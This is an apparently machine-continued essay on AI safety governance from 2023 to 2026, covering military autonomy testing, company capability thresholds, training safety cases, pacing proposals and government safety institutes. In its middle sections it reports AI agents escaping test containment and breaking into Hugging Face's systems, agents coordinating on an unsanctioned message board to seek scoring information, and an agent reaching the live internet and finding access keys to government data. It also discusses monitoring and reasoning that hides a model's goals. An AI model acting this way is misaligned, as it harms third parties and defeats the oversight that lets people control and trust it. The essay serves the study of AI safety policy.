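The case may influence other suppliers more than it influences Anthropic. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company that studies how its model fails in combat and concludes that the military should not use it there could lose the military as a customer if it puts that conclusion into its terms. It could still report the finding privately, but it would have less to gain from the research.

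### Test methods and CLARA

Technical work on assurance continued throughout. In September 2025 the Department of Defense's developmental testers, who examine systems while engineers are still building them, published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. It covers 13 problems, including vague requirements, systems that keep learning, and "black box" software whose behaviour nobody can predict in untested situations. The guide acknowledges that measures of how well people and machines work together are not yet mature. It also warns that when a machine acts without an operator, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

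Several of its methods develop ideas from the department's research a decade earlier. Bornstein had described one small study on licensing a machine like a human operator, and testers now have a chapter on certifying autonomous systems task by task. Runtime assurance runs a simpler, trusted program alongside the complex one. If a learning system steers an unmanned boat towards a pier, for example, the trusted program detects that the boat has crossed a safety limit and takes over the steering. Engineers then have to prove that the trusted program works, which is much easier than proving that the learning system does. Testers also recommend assurance cases, a broader form of the safety case, and continued testing after the military has accepted a system.

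The guidebook was useful both to people who wanted to refuse a weapon and to people who wanted to field one. But programme managers may ignore its advice, and it covers only systems that act physically. It excludes business software and decision aids. Much of Hegseth's January plan concerned these, including chatbots for three million personnel and agents that help commanders plan a campaign. The standard test methods that Trump ordered could fill the gap if they cover such software.

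DARPA's CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) aims to address the black box problem by joining machine learning to automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules by logical steps that people can check. For example, a neural network might label a vehicle as a rocket launcher, and the reasoning software might then block an attack on it under a rule against attacks within 500 metres of a hospital. An officer could see which rule stopped the attack and test whether it always does. The proof covers only the reasoning, so if the network labels an ambulance as a rocket launcher far from any hospital, the software may reach the wrong conclusion through valid steps.

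### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Trump's memorandum also required a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the new version without making it public.

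The rewrite of the directive will show whether the department wants to keep a brake on autonomous weapons in its own policy. The department told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The public text contains no such rule, but the department could now add one. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

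A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress writes requirements for testing or human control into law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them.

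## Evaluations meant to stop a release, 2023–2026

Directive 3000.09 lets named officials refuse a weapon, but in early 2023 no American official had similar power over a commercial language model. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not asking for an end to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

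No leading company announced a pause, and the signatories had no power to impose one. They had also asked for a pause of fixed length, so their proposal gave companies no test for deciding whether to hold back their own models.

The companies' own policies replaced the fixed period with a condition. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI published a draft in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company said it would test for dangerous abilities and halt development or deployment if its safeguards could not manage the risks.

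### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is a useful example because one of the company's models crossed it in 2026. The process under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI's staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One route is an attacker who uses the model to break into computer systems that would otherwise have kept the attacker out.
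2. They set two thresholds. A model with High capability would make known routes to severe harm easier, and a model with Critical capability would open new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.
3. Testers give the model tools and try to get its best performance, since a half-hearted test would miss what a determined attacker could achieve.
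4. A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. If the model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards while it develops the model, even if it never plans a release.

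On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and moved the work into more isolated computing environments. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra two days later with much stronger protections against harmful hacking.

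The release came only 27 days after the first warning. The threshold changed how OpenAI developed and protected Astra but did not keep it off the market, and OpenAI's policy never included a promise that it would. Such a threshold works as a brake only if the company is willing to judge its own safeguards inadequate.

OpenAI has revised the policy several times. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it cut the number of risk levels from four to two and removed persuasion from the framework. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment. OpenAI's limits on deployment therefore depend partly on its least cautious competitor. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices match new legal requirements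 in California and the European Union. By August it was rewriting the main framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The research that thresholds require

A company that relies on thresholds needs tests that rarely miss a dangerous model and rarely flag a harmless one. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them but also flags a fifth of the 90 harmless ones. It then flags 27 models, of which 18 are harmless. A rule that banned every flagged model would be wrong two times in three, which is one reason for companies to respond with safeguards and more tests instead. But the test also misses one dangerous model, and its result would not prompt the company to add safeguards to that model.

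Tests before release can miss whole kinds of failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on hard problems for long periods. A limited number of staff used it and saw failures that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. These failures are evidence about loss of human control, which researchers study by looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to get around oversight. Much of that evidence comes from reading a model's written reasoning, but Fortune (2026) noted that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have shown that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals.

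Testing for dangerous abilities can be dangerous, because testers often remove the safeguards that would hide what a model can do. In one exercise, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two involving an OpenAI model and 17 involving a model from another laboratory. Comparing the safety of the two laboratories' models would also require the number of attempts each made.

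Containment research studies ways to keep such tests from affecting anyone else, such as isolated environments, limits on network access, and monitors that can stop a run. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also began continually attacking its test environments with its own models to find weak points.

Companies and governments also need ways to verify that others have stopped. An inspector would have to distinguish a data centre training a powerful model from one serving customers, ideally without seeing company secrets. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. But in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts, and from outside this can look like ordinary use.

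### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. As OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, into systems at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

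METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, not for the answers.

This makes the incident strong evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence that models seek power for its own sake. The incident also complicates the case for using research as a brake on deployment. OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards its models needed, and the testing harmed another company before any release decision. A laboratory therefore has to set up containment before it measures such abilities.

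### What was held back, and why

Companies and the US government held back models or training at least six times between June and December 2026.

| What was held back | Who decided | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July | US government | Export controls, after officials judged the models' capabilities |
| Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | US government and OpenAI | Officials' view that its capabilities were similar |
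| Staff access to OpenAI's long-running model, by July | OpenAI | Failures during internal use |
| Some of OpenAI's training, for two weeks, announced in August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in and early test results on Astra |
| Work on OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | An agent's unauthorised access to the internet |
| Anthropic's next large training run, from November | Anthropic | The company's decision to slow its pace |

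The two Anthropic models were already on sale when the government acted, so the June order was more a recall than a refusal to allow their release. The Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what American companies may supply to foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), officials then decided that GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions, and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout and divide the model into restricted tiers. An October analysis by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, instead describes a government request that OpenAI followed. In either account, both holds were based on an assessment of what the models could do, but it took government pressure to hold the models back.

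*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's August pause, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The reasons were the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. If the pause had ended when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI formally decided that Astra might be Critical. The break-in was therefore probably the main cause. The test evidence had a clearer effect after the pause, when many Astra workloads stayed on hold until they met stricter security rules.

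OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Of all the holds, this one comes closest to a pure case of safety research acting as a brake. The company said it would wait for research results before going ahead, though no outsider decides whether those results are good enough.

In September an agent that OpenAI was training on search tasks reached the live internet, though it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run on 20 September and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer. In one, agents had found access keys for Department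 of Education data but collected only public information. OpenAI itself attributed the wider pause to the internet access.

Condon also quoted President Trump as telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", although his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models in June.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The September pause also showed how a safety case can give developers a reason to stop after a mishap. In its report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had also assumed that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because the engineers had written down these assumptions, they could see at once which part of the argument no longer held, even though the agent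 had done little damage.

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that companies should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn lists the proposed checks in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). A document must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the document's argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically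 if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time.

The veto is a real change from the Preparedness Framework, which let top leadership reject the safety group's advice. Under the guidelines, one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. But every reviewer works for OpenAI, and vetoing its most valuable project will take some courage. The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and promise public reports on serious incidents, though only after an investigation ends.

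A safety case is also harder to make for training than for release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system, but each round of training changes the model's behaviour. A sound argument may be out of date within days, so a safety case for training has to rely heavily on monitors.

In August OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they paused the run, so an agent could keep working for an hour. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which does not include the time needed to notice the problem. OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another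 before release.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing being monitored, on top of what the company called "great cost and delays" to research. A competitor that skips monitoring saves that money and time.

### Pacing the frontier

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes competition between AI laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two laboratories would each gain 8 units if both slowed down and 5 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 10 and the other would gain 2. Each gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 instead of 8. A laboratory could promise to slow down on the condition that its rival does the same, but that promise is worth making only if each can check on the other.

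On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to help build such checks, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they requested support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Six weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more urgent, saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

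Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that governments should require tests and be able to block or reverse a release. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that capabilities were improving too fast for work on the risks to keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements:

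- assessments of a model's risks;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the companies with access like that of employees;
- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI;
- control over the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit, the most novel of these, would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

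The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. The figures below are generations per year, assuming work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the models work. A 14-day wait allows about 15 if each generation takes ten days to build. The limit would slow progress less if engineers kept working with the older model during the wait, and a company could avoid it by calling a large improvement a small one. So the law would need a definition of "much stronger" and somebody outside the company to apply it.

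### Who should hold the brake

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because the leader keeps its lead if every company has to wait equally long, and small companies would find in-house evaluators and constant monitoring harder to afford. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

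Amodei's November proposals partly address Karpf's objection, because a law would take some decisions away from companies, including Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture is about his motives and who would benefit, but a rule that favours Anthropic could still reduce the danger. Lawmakers could also limit Anthropic's advantage by exempting companies whose models are far behind the frontier.

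Others think a slower pace isn't enough. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that in 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The argument for a full pause is that a delay helps only if researchers can use it to determine whether a model is safe. If nobody knows how to do that, 90 days will end with the same uncertainty and a stronger model. Pachocki's admission and the two failures of containment at OpenAI support this view, but they don't show how long a pause would need to last.

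Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a pause would delay great benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and that companies can build AI safely. The worry about rival states is a strong argument against a pause by one country, but a much weaker one against an international pause that inspectors could verify. Christiano's point about RLHF also applies, since companies might rush to catch up once a pause ended. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but this leaves one of the largest decisions about AI to the judgement of a company with shareholders.

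### Everyday harms

Critics also object to what this agenda leaves out. A column on the 2023 letter, reposted in techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*, cites the journalist Ezra Klein's argument that people should worry more about AI companies' business models. Chatbots that depend on advertising might learn to manipulate their users, and would be dangerous however quickly or slowly they were developed. A six-month pause in training larger models would not have affected chatbots already on sale.

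The thresholds exclude many such harms by design. In its 2025 update, OpenAI said it would track a risk under the framework only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. If a chatbot slowly made lonely people lonelier, that harm would probably fail to meet at least two of these conditions, however many people it affected. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other means, such as rules for the model's behaviour and limits on political campaigning.

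The Future of Life Institute replied to critics of its letter that harms such as discrimination and misinformation were also serious and deserved work. Defenders of thresholds can add that a company can correct a biased or manipulative chatbot after release, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. That is a good reason to reserve the strongest restrictions for irreversible harm. But a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may not recover when the company changes it, and under OpenAI's framework no amount of evidence of such harm would trigger a hold.

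## Government AI safety institutes turn towards adoption and security, 2023–2026

The thresholds AI companies set for themselves leave out many harms that build up slowly, such as bias or dependence on a chatbot. The British government meant to study some of these harms when it launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute of the same name that month. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names and presented the work as a way to protect national security and get more people using AI, though the testing changed less than the names did.

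### The original remits

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff planned to test four things:

- whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or make weapons;
- what it does to society, including bias, manipulation, psychological harm and damage to democracy;
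- whether its safeguards hold up against attack;
- whether people could lose control of it, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.

They expected to do some of the work on society after release, using data on how people used the models and reports of incidents.

The institute could supply evidence for delaying or stopping a release, but it could not stop one itself. The government wrote that it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, but hoped the institute's results would give ministers and companies early warning. In the same paper, the government also made the enabler argument, promising that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in Britain.

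The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its first tasks included reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Its May 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) quotes its reasoning: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." So both governments were already using the adoption argument before 2025. Later changes mainly affected which hazards the institutes would study.

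### New names and narrower remits

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The government expected these changes to raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy".

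Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. His department was now responsible both for testing Anthropic's models and for finding uses for them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role but, unlike the institute, could refuse a licence.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This was largely true of its work on weapons, safeguards and loss of control. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He assigned work on bias to other parts of his department, including those responsible for AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination.

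The other programmes probably don't do the same job as the institute, so moving the work to them may do harm. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports solutions, whereas the institute had planned to measure bias in the most advanced models, partly before release. Measuring a bias that nobody knows how to fix is useful, but such work is unlikely to do well in a competition for solutions. One critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* complained that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias after promising to deal with such harms through the institute. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the closer partnership with the military's science laboratory because frontier models have security weaknesses themselves.

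In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, replaced the American institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards that NIST develops with industry are voluntary. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety and vulnerabilities.

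By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* page describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Focusing on demonstrable risks keeps testers away from speculation, but it may also exclude a danger that nobody has looked for yet, since someone has to study a risk before demonstrating it.

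The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty could conflict with its testing work. If its staff found a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify restricting the model, and the centre might then have to argue against the restriction.

### What they published before and after

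Before its name changed, the American institute tested a model with its British counterpart ahead of release and drafted guidelines on preventing misuse, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. Since then, the centre has worked on the statistics of model evaluations, the monitoring of AI systems in use, and how laboratories should respond to incidents during training and testing. Most of this work would suit either institute. A related NIST consortium is similarly mixed. Its stated focus is "innovation and adoption", but all six of its task groups work on measurement and evaluation.

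The clearest difference is that five of the 16 items the centre has published since June 2025 concern Chinese models, and none of the earlier ones do. Official research also continued to cover political bias in Chinese models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. It also told the centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, as CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan, shows.

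The published list may be a poor record of the tests on American models. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the centre could not publish some of its assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also wrote that it had stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and he put these reports to Lutnick as questions. But the turnover he describes would disrupt any laboratory, with one head of the centre leaving after four days in April 2026 and the next resigning in July after three months.

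By the spring of 2024, Britain's institute had started testing models before their release and had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on AI's effects on society. That research continued after the institute changed its name. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in which 19 language models discussed politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute's 2023 remit included manipulation, which is neither a weapon nor an ordinary crime, so its researchers had more freedom than the press release suggested.

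The two institutes also kept working together. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This was the kind of work both governments had wanted in 2023.

### The network and the assurance market

The institutes belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name describes the members' work without stating its purpose, which perhaps makes it easier for governments with different aims to stay. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation.

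Britain was meanwhile trying to create a market for some of the work its institute had given up. In September 2025 the technology department published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to help independent firms check AI systems for buyers, much as auditors check accounts. The problems it listed were the uneven quality of the checks, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems, and too little innovation. The department committed £11 million to a fund for new assurance methods, compared with the £100 million the government had promised in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute.

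In a market, customers can pay for far more checking than a government laboratory could do, but they will pay only for the kind they want. In a hypothetical case, a council buys software that ranks applicants for housing. If the council fears a lawsuit, it may pay a firm to check whether the software treats disabled applicants fairly. The applicants can't order the check themselves, because they have no contract with anyone. The firm also has to please whoever pays it, and it may get little business if it becomes known for failing the systems it checks.

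### The evidence of a retreat

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, a study published by Lawfare, traced the same movement through international meetings and agreements.

| Forum | Before 2025 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | A 2023 code of conduct asked developers to test for biological threats and self-replicating models | A statement on AI and prosperity promoted adoption and never used the word "safety" |
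| AI summits | Bletchley and Seoul concentrated on safety | Paris concentrated on economic opportunity, and the US vice president criticised "hand-wringing about safety" |
| Munich Security Conference | AI companies pledged in 2024 to limit risks to elections | The pledge had expired and nobody tried to replace it |
| NATO | A 2024 strategy had a section on misuse | A plan called for using new technology within 24 months and accepted some "acquisition and procedural risks" |

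Kraus makes a convincing case that the language changed. But he chose the texts himself, and work can continue after documents stop using the word for it. He also lists counterexamples, including 18 new Californian laws, joint tests by the institutes and an international scientific report on AI safety, though he thinks such cases are increasingly rare.

Whether 2025 looks like a change of direction also depends on the starting year. G7 governments were mostly enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018 and became more cautious after the release of ChatGPT, so the caution of 2023 may have been the exception and 2025 a return to normal.

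President Trump's election explains only part of the change. France had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its founders, a former minister, had warned that the costs of the law could kill the company. Kraus also points to competition with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable.

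Official language has been a poor predictor of whether a government will stop a release. The Commerce Department had removed "safety" from the centre's name, yet ten months after Kraus published his study, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### Why the Action Plan paid for safety research

The Action Plan criticised "onerous regulation" but also called for research that safety researchers had wanted for years. It started from the view that good models were already available and that large organisations were too slow to use them. In CNAS's copy, the plan attributed this slowness to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated rules and a lack of clear standards, and recommended a "try-first" culture.

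The plan's argument for research on the models themselves has four steps:

1. Engineers often can't explain why a frontier model gave a particular answer.
2. They therefore find it hard to predict what the model will do next.
3. This makes such models hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.
4. Research that makes models easier to understand, control and protect would let the government use them there.

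The first two steps are sound, but the third holds only if somebody insists on evidence before using a model. A commander who doesn't ask for evidence can use an unpredictable model without waiting for the research. The argument therefore depends on the testers and certifying officials whose requirements the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy listed among possible "blockers". If the Pentagon drops those requirements, it also loses much of its reason to pay for the research.

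### AI Forge

The plan told DARPA to start a research programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Commerce Department's centre. They launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, four days before President Trump's national security memorandum on AI gave similar research priority. It began with three areas:

- AI interpretability tries to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people.
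- AI control develops ways to keep AI systems within limits that people set and to correct or stop them when necessary.
- Adversarial robustness tries to keep a system working properly while an enemy attacks or deceives it.

Each area had five challenges. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's first report, the challenges came largely from a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. The organisers also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with the people who wrote it. They promised to revise the list every six months. By November they had reduced it to nine challenges and added a fourth area, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One assurance challenge is to determine whether people can justify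 continuing to trust a system for a given mission when conditions change.

According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a Governing Council chooses the projects, and Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the applications and contracts. Eleven of the 13 government sponsors are military or intelligence bodies. Universities do the research, using models and computing power provided by others.

DARPA has published no total budget for AI Forge. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Matthew Marge, the programme manager, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year, and the first round capped each project at $1.5 million. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million, excluding computing, which would be a useful sum for universities but small for the Pentagon.

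Marge called the challenges the most pressing technical hurdles in "advanced AI adoption", much as York had begun with a list of barriers in 2018. NSF says the programme's hypothesis is that "pre-competitive" research, meaning work whose results rival companies can share, will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Testing this would require comparing how quickly agencies adopt systems that use the research and similar systems that don't. Instead, project teams have to demonstrate their results to the Governing Council. These demonstrations test whether a method works, but not whether it speeds adoption. In August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so the comparison wasn't yet possible.

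### Problems that companies had left alone

DARPA says AI Forge complements commercial work because its challenges lack "immediate commercial payoff" and so receive too little money. This is only partly true of the challenges it lists. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had interpretability teams, and any company that sells a chatbot has reason to defend it against attempts to trick it. But both interpretability teams had recently moved towards practical work with quicker results, which leaves more room for a public funder to support slower projects.

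The claim is more convincing for problems that trouble a buyer more than a developer. One of the original challenges was to find out why a system failed after a long series of steps, without access to its inner workings. Suppose an AI agent that plans ammunition deliveries misreads a depot's code and sends shells to the wrong base nine days later. The developer could examine the model, but the army may have only a record of what the agent did. A developer also has little reason to pay for a tool that lets customers prove its product was at fault.

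Another challenge is to keep teams of AI agents working after an enemy takes over one of them. This matters more to an army than to a company selling office software. A third challenge is to develop security tests reliable enough for officials who certify systems. Such tests could speed up a purchase or give an official grounds to refuse one, and the results will be available to outsiders because AI Forge expects projects to use open-source licences. Research funded to promote adoption can therefore also hold back deployment.

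The argument also led DARPA to treat some questions as already settled. One challenge dealt with systems that keep learning in the field, where an enemy could feed them false data. DARPA asked researchers to make such systems secure, on the grounds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A funder unsure of the benefits would first have asked when a military system should be allowed to keep learning at all. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's panel had considered switching the learning off. The second list no longer names continual learning as a separate challenge.

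The choice of participants probably explains some of the omissions. Companies know which problems they have neglected, and military officials know what their systems need to do. But neither group would be the first to raise the fears of civilians near a battlefield, or to suggest that people rather than AI should do a task. Companies also gain influence by taking part. DARPA tells them that AI Forge will help them "shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, which includes the methods that others may use to judge the companies' products.

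### An advocate of restraint makes the case for adoption

People who want to slow AI down also argue that safety helps adoption. Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which called for the six-month pause in 2023. In testimony to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, published by openparliament.ca, he called the supposed conflict between safety and productivity an industry "talking point". He said the main barrier to wider use of AI was that "people simply don't trust" the systems.

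Aguirre proposed an alternative to the Action Plan's "try-first" culture. He wanted companies to build tools for particular purposes, such as mathematics or keeping a calendar, instead of general systems meant to replace human workers. An independent body would test each system before it went on sale. Aguirre was using the argument that safety helps adoption to support a brake on deployment, since such testing is of little use unless the body can keep some products off the market.

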